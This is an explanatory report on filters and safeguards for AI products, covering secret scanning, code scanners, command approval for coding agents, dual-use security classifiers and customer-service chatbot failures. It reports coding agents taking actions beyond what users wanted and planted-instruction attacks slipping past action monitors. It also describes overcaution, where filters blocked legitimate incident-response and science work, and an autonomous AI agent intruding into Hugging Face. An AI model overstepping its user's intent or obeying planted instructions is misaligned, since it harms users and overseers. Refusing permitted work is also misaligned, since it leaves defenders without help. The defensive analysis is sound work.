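A filter can check a text against a written policy fast enough to run before a chatbot starts to answer. Without reasoning, Nemotron 3.5 took an average of 33 milliseconds to judge a text under a custom policy, on one H100 graphics processor handling one request at a time. Written reasoning made filters more than ten times slower in tests by Li and colleagues. Their filter replaces most of the written reasoning with ten internal steps that produce no text, and it ran about 11 times faster than the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. It still names the broken rule, but staff cannot read how it reached the verdict.

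Large general models also cost more per message. Judging all 4,000 Bluesky posts under the full policy cost about $49 with Gemini 3.5 and $63 with GPT-5.6, or about 1.2 and 1.6 cents a post. At those prices, a service with a million messages a day would pay $12,000 to $16,000 a day, though messages without images should cost less.

OpenAI has used as much as 16% of the total computing for some recent launches on safety reasoning. To avoid keeping users waiting, it sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background while the product responds, and intervenes later if the result is "unsafe".

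## Coding assistants: leaked credentials, unsafe code and risky commands

A filter trained to catch violent or abusive text works badly on code, because programmers use violent words for routine operations and damaging text often contains no alarming words. For example, programmers kill processes, inject dependencies, measure attack surfaces and exploit the sorted order of a list.

| Text | What it means | Risk |
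|---|---|---|
| "Kill the child if the parent dies" | Stop a program when the one that started it stops | None |
| "Inject the payment service" | Pass one part of a program to another | None |
| `password = "harbour-violet-29"` | The code contains a working password | Anyone who can read the code can log in |
| `git push --force` | Replace the shared history of a project | Colleagues may lose work |

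A coding assistant has to catch leaked credentials, insecure or copied code, and destructive commands. It also has to handle requests for help with hacking, where the right response depends on the user's purpose.

### Credentials

Credentials leak when developers leave them in code that other people can read. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports leaks in 1.5% of all public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, and in 3.2% of those that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, helped write. According to SC Media, the gap began to close around September 2025, so the higher figure may not describe current models. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found in a collection of real conversations that developers also paste credentials into their prompts. A filter should therefore check prompts as well as the assistant's output.

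GitHub's *Clearer names for secret scanning detector types* (2026) separates provider secrets, which a particular service issues, from generic secrets, which are not tied to a particular service. GitHub uses regular expressions to find provider secrets and a language model to find passwords. It can also stop developers from uploading code that contains a credential, but according to *GitHub Adds 37 New Secret Detectors in March*, it does this by default only for token types whose patterns cause few false alarms.

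The patterns produce far more false alarms when they cover every kind of credential. SecretBench, a public dataset, contains the results of running 761 regular expressions on 818 GitHub repositories. The expressions matched 97,479 possible credentials, and people checked each one in context. Only 15,084 of them, about 15%, were real.

*Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* tested whether a language model could pick out real secrets from a set of candidate strings. For each candidate, the model received the string and about 200 characters of surrounding code, and answered "Secret" or "Non-sensitive". The researchers tried GPT-4o with zero, one and several examples. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 24,000 labelled candidates.

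Their test set had 1,500 real credentials and 1,500 false ones, so the last column shows precision recalculated with Bayes' rule for SecretBench's rate of 15% real credentials.

| Check applied to the candidates | Recall | Precision on the test | Precision at the 15% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 15% |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 86% | 82% | 46% |
| GPT-4o, one example | 98% | 86% | 53% |
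| GPT-4o, several examples | 95% | 93% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 97.5% | 99.7% | 98.5% |

When given several examples, GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 7% of the false candidates. At that rate, it would raise about 5,600 false alarms on all of SecretBench, compared with 82,395 for the patterns alone.

The fine-tuned model made 4 false alarms and 37 misses on the 3,000 test items, for an F1 of 0.985. Four false alarms are too few to estimate a rate precisely, but even with ten, the model's precision at the 15% rate would be about 96%. Without fine-tuning, the same model had an F1 of 0.41 with no examples and 0.79 with several. The model is also small enough to run on a firm's own computer, where it took 0.19 seconds per candidate, so the firm need not send suspected passwords to another company to check whether they are real.

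Some of the 37 misses were disagreements over labels. SecretBench counts certain public keys as sensitive, for instance, and the model did not. Others were long private keys that did not fit in the model's input. The score could be lower on a new firm's code, because the training and test items came from the same pool and probably share repositories and coding styles.

The recall in the first row is also 100% only because the dataset consists entirely of items that a pattern found. The model never receives a credential that the patterns missed. If the patterns found 80% of a firm's credentials, adding the fine-tuned model would raise precision, but the two together would find only 78%. Mishra showed that patterns can miss a genuine key because of the characters next to it, and a better model would not recover that key.

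### Newer credential checks

A classifier that reads the whole file does not depend on patterns. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that can run on a laptop and labels every token as harmless or as one of eight kinds of private data, including secrets. On CredData, a set of code files with labelled credentials, its token-level recall was 96.5% and its precision 75%, for an F1 of 0.84. Its F1 was only 0.62 when it had to mark exactly where each credential began and ended. Exact boundaries matter if the filter masks the text instead of just raising an alert.

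The classifier relies heavily on nearby words. In invented sentences, it found 71% of secrets when a clue to what they were came just before them, and 36% when there was no clue. It can therefore easily miss a password alone on a line.

How code uses a string can also show whether the string is a real credential. In *Argus*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people check 2,000 randomly chosen alerts from TruffleHog, a widely used scanner, and fewer than 3.4% were genuine leaks. Many of the rest were placeholders, default values and other harmless strings. Their system, also called Argus, starts from TruffleHog's alerts and has language models examine the string, then the text around it, then the other project files that refer to it. A private key in its own file looks the same in a tutorial as in a payment system, but the code that loads it usually shows which of the two it belongs to.

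On 97 test cases, Argus had a precision of 96% and a recall of 95%. GPT-4o alone had a similar recall, 93%, but a precision of 72%. Most of the improvement came from checking other files. Without that step, Argus's accuracy fell from 95% to 77%. However, more than half of the test cases were real leaks, a much higher share than among TruffleHog's alerts. Argus wrongly flagged about 2 of the 41 harmless cases. If that rate held for all of TruffleHog's alerts, only about 40% of the alerts Argus kept would be real leaks, which is still about twelve times the share for TruffleHog alone.

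GitHub now uses a similar check on its AI-detected secrets. It gives a language model a few facts about how the code uses a string, such as whether it ends up in a login request, instead of the whole file. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* reports that this removed 75.76% of a set of alerts that customers had confirmed as false. GitHub says detection remains strong but does not report how many real secrets the check also removed, so the improvement is hard to judge.

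Newer general models also find most credentials without being given a pattern to match. In Appen's *Security Benchmark*, which contains only 16 hard-coded secrets, 21 recent models found an average of 87% of them, and the best found 15 (94%). None of the five models with the highest recall across all types of flaw were among the five with the highest F1, which suggests that the models that found the most flaws also raised many false alarms.

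### Insecure code

Code can be unsafe without containing any secret. Suppose an assistant writes this line for a shop's website:

`query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = " + order_id`

If `order_id` comes straight from a web form, a visitor can type database commands into the form and the database will run them. This flaw is called SQL injection. The safe version passes the order number separately, so the database treats it only as a value.

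Static analysis looks for such flaws without running the program. Semgrep, a free tool, matches patterns against the structure of the source code, as *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) explains. A rule might match a database query built by joining strings. GitHub's CodeQL first turns the code into a database that records data flow, or where each value comes from and goes. Analysts then query that database, as *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes. A query can check whether any value from a web form reaches a database command, even through several functions.

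CodeQL and Semgrep both miss many flaws in AI-written code. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), people judged 39% of the generated samples to be vulnerable. CodeQL caught 34% of these with a precision of 67%, and Semgrep caught 54% with a precision of 52%. *Broken by Default* (2026) used a mathematical solver to prove that 1,055 flaws in AI-written code were exploitable. Six static tools together missed 97.8% of the proven flaws. When models reviewed their own code, they found 70 of 89 proven flaws, so a separate review can help even if the same model does it. Telling models to write secure code lowered the share of vulnerable code by only 4 percentage points.

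*RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) compared 15 scanners on 26 deliberately insecure Python projects built for teaching. The projects had 676 labelled flaws and 120 traps, pieces of safe code that look dangerous. The language models could search each project and open its files.

| Scanner | Type | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | Rules | 20.5% | 17.5% |
| Snyk | Rules and data flow | 28.2% | 16.7% |
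| SonarQube | Rules | 61.1% | 6.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General language model | 78.5% | 49.8% |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | General language model | 92.7% | 26.3% |
| Kolega.Dev | Specialised system using a language model | 38.8% | 80.9% |

Language models outperformed rule-based tools by the widest margin when finding a flaw required analyzing what the code did. They found 95% of SQL injection flaws, while the rule-based tools found 32%.

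Pellew and Raza work for the company that sells Kolega.Dev, though they have published the labels and the scanners' raw output. The projects are public, so the language models may have seen descriptions of the flaws during training. Every scanner's precision would probably be lower on most commercial code, because the projects have about one flaw for every 30 lines and are much less secure. The test ran the rule-based tools with their default settings, and they can do better with settings chosen for the project.

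Small models can do the same job badly. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) tested three open models, which flagged licence notices, comments and the standard Python constant `calendar.MONDAY` as security problems.

Developers of these tools disagree about whether missed flaws or false alarms matter more. Pellew and Raza give recall nine times the weight of precision, because an attacker needs only one flaw. Kolega.Dev ranks first under that weighting, but with equal weights it falls to sixth and Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes first. OpenAI tuned its own code reviewer for precision and accepted slightly lower recall, reasoning that developers bypass a noisy tool. That choice makes sense for comments that appear while someone is working. In an audit before a release, higher recall is worth more false alarms because someone has set aside time to read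 the results.

Coding assistants can combine rule-based checks with a language model. GitHub's *What is an Application Card?* describes Copilot Autofix, which uses a language model to suggest a repair when CodeQL finds a problem in a proposed change. The CodeQL rule gives the developer a specific reason for the alert, and running CodeQL again shows whether the repair cleared the alert. The developer also needs to run the project's tests, because the second CodeQL run does not show whether the program still works.

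### Code copied from public projects

A language model sometimes reproduces code from its training data, and the code's licence may require credit or restrict its use. A filter can detect this by splitting public code into overlapping runs of tokens, storing a short fingerprint of each run, and looking up the fingerprints of every new suggestion. GitHub Copilot has a setting that blocks suggestions matching public code. If users allow matches, Copilot can show them where the code appears and under which licence.

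The length of the matching run serves as a threshold. A run of ten tokens would match thousands of unrelated projects, because there are only so many ways to open a file or write a loop, while requiring several hundred would miss shorter copied functions. A match of any length shows only that the same text exists elsewhere. The developer still has to find out who wrote it first and whether the licence allows the use, which may require legal advice for a large block of code.

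### Lists of permitted commands

Coding agents also run commands, which can delete files or send them to another computer. The simplest check is an allow list of commands that always run and a deny list of commands that never do. The allow list might include `git status`, which only displays information, and the deny list might include `git push --force`. The user must approve any command on neither list before it runs.

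Like other pattern rules, lists are fast and predictable, but they work less well when the danger depends on the situation. For example, `rm -r build` deletes a folder called "build" and everything in it. This is routine if the computer can generate the files again, but disastrous if the folder holds the only copy of someone's work.

A cautious list therefore interrupts users often, and many respond by allowing too much. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many had allowed every command that starts with "python", even though a Python program can do nearly anything the user can. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found the same habit among a sizable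 minority of users inside OpenAI.

Asking the user for permission each time is also weak protection. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had no real project to lose, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work, but the decline within sessions suggests fatigue also contributed.

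### Models that judge each action

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of these requests with a policy-reading model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the order of the checks:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, along with narrow rules that the user has written. Auto mode suspends very broad rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead, because developers can review and undo them.
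3. A model judges everything else, including shell commands and requests to websites. It gives a quick yes or no and is told to block if in doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the model judges the action again, this time reasoning before it decides.

The policy has more than 20 rules about what to block, with exceptions, and a firm can add its own. The model receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to approve a bad action. After a block, the agent looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the user.

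OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox, a restricted area where commands can change only certain files and cannot use the network. A separate model, Auto-review, approves or rejects requests to act outside the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected 7. Codex found another way to continue after 4 of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after 3.

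Both companies have published error rates.

| Agent | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% missed |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% missed |
| Claude Code | The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% missed |
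| Codex | Real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved | 0.9% rejected |
| Codex | Synthetic actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 9.7% missed |
| Codex | Synthetic attacks using planted instructions | 0.7% missed |

The table does not show which agent has the better check. Anthropic's 0.4% is a share of all actions, while OpenAI's 0.9% is a share of the few that try to leave the sandbox. As a share of all actions, OpenAI's figure is 0.07%. OpenAI's 0.7% covers only some types of attack. It rises to 9.8% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although OpenAI considers most of the additional misses minor.

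The 17% comes from the most realistic test of misses, but that test included only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The quick check alone missed 6.6% of these actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the reasoning step cut wrong blocks by a factor of about 20 but more than doubled the misses.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who writes "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes) has not clearly agreed to a forced push that overwrites its history. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an 81% miss rate in a stress test built around such ambiguous requests. That figure shows the risk of vague instructions and should not be read as an estimate for ordinary work.

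Wrong blocks do comparatively little harm, because the agent usually only has to try again. If 10 in every 10,000 actions were dangerous, a check with Anthropic's error rates would stop about 8 of them and wrongly block about 40 harmless ones, so most of its blocks would be mistakes.

Later changes to auto mode gave the model more information. It now receives a list of unsaved changes before a command that could discard them, and is told before an upload whether the destination is public or private. Apollo Research, a safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks before and after a round of such improvements, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never received some of the attacks, so the gain was not limited to examples it had prepared for.

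Anthropic also commissioned a comparison with Codex. None of 720 attempts to plant instructions succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's models with auto mode off, so the difference reflects the models more than the check.

Fixed rules are still better for actions that should never happen, whatever the user has asked for. Anthropic has added rules of this kind, called "hard denies", which cover sending code or secrets to outside services. A sandbox also limits the damage from a command that the model wrongly approves. OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns that the reviewer judges only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary, and that it should supplement a well-designed sandbox, not replace it. For high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on, Anthropic still recommends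 that people review the agent's actions themselves.

The table matches each task to the kind of filter that suits it.

| Task | Main filter | Additional check |
|---|---|---|
| Keys with a known format | Pattern rules | Ask the issuing service whether the key still works |
| Passwords and other generic secrets | Trained classifier | Language model that checks how the code uses the string |
| Insecure code | Static analysis for known flaws; language model for the rest | The project's own tests |
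| Copied code | Text matching | Person who checks the licence |
| Commands that are always safe or never allowed | Allow and deny lists | Sandbox |
| Commands whose risk depends on the situation | Policy-reading model | Sandbox; human approval for high-stakes systems |

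## Coding assistants: security requests that could serve attack or defence

A coding assistant also receives requests for help with hacking, and many would serve a defender as well as an attacker. Suppose a user writes, "Find a way past the login on this website and prove that it works." The user may be a penetration tester, hired by the site's owner to attack it and report its weak points, or may be a thief. Either way, the assistant would have to find a vulnerability (a flaw that lets someone misuse a program) and write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw).

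Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows how a company can filter security requests that could serve attack or defence, and the drawbacks of doing so. When Anthropic launched it on 9 June 2026, the company also gave the same underlying model, without the filters on security requests, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies under the name Claude Mythos 5. The filters are therefore most of the difference between Fable 5, which anyone can buy, and Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserves for organisations it trusts.

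### Four categories of request

Fable 5's filters are trained classifiers, and Anthropic trains them to tell four categories of security request apart.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a water or power system | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known defenders |
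| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large share |
| Benign use | Fixing known flaws; analysing logs after an attack | Allow |

"Block" here means that Fable 5 does not answer. A weaker model usually answers instead.

The categories reflect whether attackers or defenders gain more from the help. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is far more useful to attackers than to defenders. Some prohibited activities have defensive uses. For example, a security team might copy data out of its own network to see whether anyone notices. Anthropic still prohibits help with this because the technique is common in real attacks and can do great harm.

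High-risk dual-use requests are harder to handle because they ask for work that penetration testers routinely do. According to Anthropic, legitimate and harmful requests differ in who is doing the work and with whose permission. A user can state both in the prompt, but an attacker could lie about them.

Anthropic wants to let Fable 5 search for vulnerabilities that other widely available models could also find, and to block searches for those that only Fable 5 could find. The policy makes sense, since an attacker gains little from Fable 5 if another model would do the same job. But it is hard for a classifier to apply, because "Check this file for security flaws" reads the same whether the file contains an obvious mistake or one that only a few experts could spot. The correct classification also changes whenever a competitor releases a better model, so the training labels go out of date.

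### The safety margin and the fallback

Anthropic deliberately makes the classifiers act on many requests that are probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this as a safety margin, meaning a request must look very clearly safe to get through. Suppose 3% of the people who ask for a list of the services running on a public server are attackers. A filter with a threshold of 0.05 lets the request through, but one with a threshold of 0.02 stops it, and 97 of every 100 users it stops are harmless.

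The margin is much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier Anthropic model, and covers much of the low-risk category and some benign requests. The model went offline on 12 June because of US export controls. Before relaunching it on 1 July, Anthropic added a classifier that flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

The classifiers seem to work on direct requests. In Anthropic's launch tests, which used such requests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks.

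At launch, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the requests that the classifiers flagged, and the user saw a notice. A false alarm therefore inconveniences the user less than a refusal would, which justifies a lower threshold for flagging requests.

How much users lose when Opus 4.8 takes over from Fable 5 depends on the task. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks it took over. The combined pass rate of 22.0% implies that Opus took over about 15% of the tasks. The gap of about five points is only a rough measure of what users lose, because the two models handled different tasks.

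After a fallback, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a guide to the later Opus 5 and 5.5 models. The conversation may then fall back again, because it still contains the flagged request. Companies that build on these models through Anthropic's API have to set up the fallback themselves, or a flagged request gets no answer.

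### What "less than 5% of sessions" measures

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes both correct and mistaken fallbacks, so it is not a false-positive rate, and it covers biology, chemistry and distillation (training a rival model on Fable 5's answers) as well as security. But if nearly all sessions were harmless, the classifiers can't have interrupted much more than 5% of the harmless ones.

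An average over all users can also hide a high rate among security workers. The numbers below are invented.

| Users | Sessions | Sessions with a fallback | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security workers | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Everyone else | 980 | 25 | 2.6% |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |

The total is consistent with Anthropic's figure, yet security workers lose Fable 5 in three out of four sessions.

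Test scores show a similar concentration of refusals in science. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when evaluators counted Fable 5's refusals as wrong answers, the model's overall score fell only to 74.92%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The model must have refused more than a third of those questions to cause such a large drop.

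A company therefore needs to measure its own fallback rate. *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*, by the business file storage provider Box, recommends this because the rate shows which kinds of work the classifiers interrupt, and the company can use it as evidence when applying for wider access. It also suggests sending explicit security work straight to Opus 4.8, so that the model does not change halfway through a task.

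### A blocked investigation

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff used language models to reconstruct the attack from the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading models from commercial providers, but the providers' filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code. The staff then ran the analysis on their own computers with GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Z.ai.

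According to a later Hugging Face report covered by Fortune (2026), the models that "refused a large part of that work" were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and the intrusion came from a combination of OpenAI models, including one that OpenAI had not yet released.

Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response as benign, so the filter blocked work it was meant to allow. This probably happened because a log of an attack consists largely of attack commands. A filter that reacts to those commands makes the same mistake as one that flags a parcel firm's customer for quoting a driver's threat. Falling back from Fable to Opus would not have solved the problem, since Opus also refused much of the work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, warns that the company's filters may also interrupt malware analysis, although Fable 5's benign list includes taking malware apart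 to see how it works.

Cisco Talos' *The Safety Penalty* uses the Hugging Face case to argue that such filters help attackers. Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, points out that an analyst whose model refuses to explain a piece of malware has to do the work by hand, while the attacker can choose an open model with few restrictions. Talos recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse, and suggests several ways to keep an unrestricted model available, such as automatically sending each refused request to a smaller model that the team controls. In a newsletter, a Talos writer who supports guardrails in principle argues that security teams should set their own and be able to suspend particular ones with authorisation.

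Anthropic's main reason for the filters is that Fable 5 could give attackers help they could not get elsewhere. Criminals can make money from hacking, so the company expects them to put effort into misusing the model. It also says cautious filters let it release the model sooner to everyone else. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an incident, but it does not treat its experience as an argument against filters on hosted models.

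The disagreement depends largely on how far Fable 5 is ahead of models without such filters. Talos says open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. Anthropic says the model behind Fable 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other. Both can be right, because the gap may differ by task. GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse an attack log, so blocking that work on Fable 5 gave the public little protection. But GLM-5.2 may not match Fable 5 at finding a new flaw in a bank's software, and if it doesn't, a filter on that work would protect the public more.

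The case is also weak evidence of how much filters delay defenders. Talos says that changing models delayed the response, but Hugging Face reports that AI let it finish in hours an analysis that usually takes days. A team without its own computers and a suitable model could have lost much more time.

### Retuning the biology classifier

A company can reduce unwanted fallbacks after launch, as Anthropic did with its biology filter. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because waiting for a narrower classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The August 2026 update described earlier used new definitions and training data, and it cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests.

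The new definitions describe harmless uses in detail, and experts inside and outside Anthropic commented on them. Users should now rarely be switched away from Fable 5 when they ask about symptoms or lab results. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with that work could look like a request for help with a poison.

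Suppose the same set of questions caused 100 fallbacks before the update and 15 after it. If the new classifier catches everything it should, the requests behind the 85 removed fallbacks were all harmless by the new definitions, and at most 15% of the original fallbacks were justified. If some of the 85 involved dual-use research, the update also let through requests that Anthropic still wants to stop. Without a published miss rate, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the drop came from removing false alarms.

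An anonymous probe of Fable 5 does not settle the matter because it predates the update and used only 120 questions. With a sample that small, a measured rate of 50% could be wrong by about nine percentage points in either direction.

Part of the drop also reflects a change of policy. The classifier was meant to block nearly all biology at launch, so if a question about lab results triggered a fallback in June, that was correct under the rules at the time. Raising the threshold alone would also have let through more of the dangerous questions, while retraining gave the classifier a chance to distinguish them from harmless ones.

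The same method may help less in security, where a penetration tester and a thief ask about the same subject in the same words. In biology, a written definition can separate a question about a blood test from one about modifying a virus because the subjects differ. Anthropic's September 2026 list of the categories in which its classifiers had the lowest false-positive rates included biology but not cybersecurity.

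### Verifying the user

Anthropic and OpenAI both let security professionals apply for looser filters. Applicants supply evidence that can't be established from a prompt, such as proof of who they are and whom they work for. This evidence changes the probability that the same request is harmful. Suppose attackers send 5% of the public's requests for an exploit, but only 0.1% of those from verified professionals. If the threshold for blocking is 2%, a filter should block the request from an unverified user and allow it from a verified one.

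PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI started its programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added higher tiers. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products. The table compares it with Anthropic's programme.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Defense, Red Team, Specialized | Blue, Red |
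| Open to individuals | Defense only | Blue only |
| What it checks | Identity, type of security work, security controls | Identity, intended use, risk |
| Work on another firm's systems | Needs separate approval | Needs the owner's explicit permission |
| Data retention | Required, with exemptions for some customers | Approval does not include zero retention |

Anthropic says that ordinary developers can review code, patch known flaws and sort through security alerts without verification. OpenAI's Blue tier is for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response, and its Red tier is for authorised attacks on systems.

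Delay is the most obvious drawback. Anthropic aims to send a decision, or a request for more information, within seven business days. Customers who use Mythos through another company's cloud wait about five more business days after approval. The attacker moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, so a security team has to apply before it needs the access.

Identity checks are especially burdensome for individuals. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI asks them for government identification and runs a know-your-customer check like those banks use. It also requires a paid plan and a physical security key that makes a verified account harder to steal. The programme is not available in every region. After a technical error in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected individuals and told them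 to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

Data retention poses a different problem, because the records of a break-in can include working passwords and customers' details. Anthropic wants to keep verified users' data so that it can detect misuse, which is reasonable when it has loosened the filter. At Fable 5's launch, it also announced that it would keep all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, whether or not the user was verified, and log every time its staff looked at the data. Hugging Face said one benefit of using its own model was that none of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials left its systems.

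Some legitimate defenders will not qualify. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and it works with the US government to review applicants for its highest tier. OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard filters in the Blue tier. Independent researchers can't apply for the Red tier, so they get looser filters only on older models such as GPT-6 Sol.

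Filters are still necessary after verification, because an approved user can attack a system without permission. OpenAI warns that its safeguards may stop high-risk or ambiguous requests even after approval. Looser filters are off by default in Daybreak. An organisation has to enable them for particular people or projects, so the rest of its staff keep the standard ones.

Anthropic also gives defenders access to the stronger model through a finished product. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the company announced that Mythos 5 was available in Claude Security and that tools from partner companies would follow. A product built for a particular defensive job can restrict what users ask the model to do, so the filter has less to classify.

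### Newer models and delayed releases

A developer can also reduce the need for filtering by making a model less skilled at hacking. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic kept security tasks out of Opus 5's training, and that security requests to Opus 5 fall back less often than those to Fable 5.

The rules for Opus 5 and 5.5 also distinguish between source code and compiled programs, which a classifier can do from the request. Users can ask these models to scan source code for flaws, but a request to scan a compiled program, the form in which companies usually distribute software, may fall back to Opus 4.8. A company normally has the source code of its own software, while an outsider often has only the compiled version. This is an imperfect clue to whether a request serves attack or defence, because anyone can download the source code of an open-source project, and a defender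 studying malware seldom has its source code.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of someone using a model for a cyberattack depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. Johnson, in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), quotes him as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei wrote that these classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.

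In June, Anthropic relied on a wide safety margin to release Fable 5 sooner. A model that is better at hacking can do more damage when the filter misses a harmful request, so the filter has to lower its threshold for blocking requests, which interrupts more defenders. A more accurate classifier would let Anthropic release such a model without interrupting so many of them.

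## Customer service: personal data, off-topic requests and false promises

A filter trained to catch violence, hate speech or hacking would miss most of the mistakes that cost customer-service teams money. A bot can leak an address, ignore a request for a human agent or promise a refund the firm does not offer, all in polite language.

### Two public failures

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to look for a reduced bereavement fare. The site's chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. The reply linked to a page that excluded trips already taken. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the refund.

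Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, where Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal held that the airline is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. It found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, a total of C$812.02. The sum is small, but a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to many customers.

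A policy-reading model could have caught the error if it had received the bereavement page along with the chatbot's reply, because the two contradict each other. *A Word of Caution*, by the Canadian law firm McMillan, notes that the decision does not make clear whether the chatbot used AI. If staff wrote its answers in advance, they could have checked each one against the policy before publishing it, and a live filter may not have been necessary.

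Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*, reports that in January 2024 a London musician, Ashley Beauchamp, could not get the parcel firm DPD's chatbot to connect him to a human agent. He asked it for a joke and then for a poem about its failings, and it wrote both. It also swore when asked and called DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world". DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the chatbot.

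A word list applied to replies would have caught the swearing, and an off-topic filter could have stopped the requests for a joke and a poem. Neither would have helped Beauchamp find his parcel. The most useful check would have detected that he wanted a human agent and transferred him.

Filters on customers' language can also embarrass a firm. In January 2025, a Virgin Money customer asked the bank's chatbot about merging two accounts, and it told him not to "use words like that", apparently because he had typed "virgin". The bank said the cause was more complicated than a ban on one word (Hogg, 2025, *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’*). The chatbot was an older one, and the bank's newer one did not repeat the mistake. A firm can prevent the most obvious errors of this kind by testing a filter on its own brand and product names.

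### Personal data

Customers type card numbers that the main model does not need, and a bot's replies can reveal names and addresses. Pattern rules work well for data with a fixed form. *Hardening x402* (2026) tested them on the data that accompanies payments by AI agents. The rules found nearly all email addresses, bank account numbers, card numbers and US social security numbers, with no false alarms. They found 78% of phone numbers but no names. Adding a trained model raised the share found to 97% for phone numbers and 55% for names. Many of the names were inside web addresses, so the model should find names more reliably in ordinary sentences.

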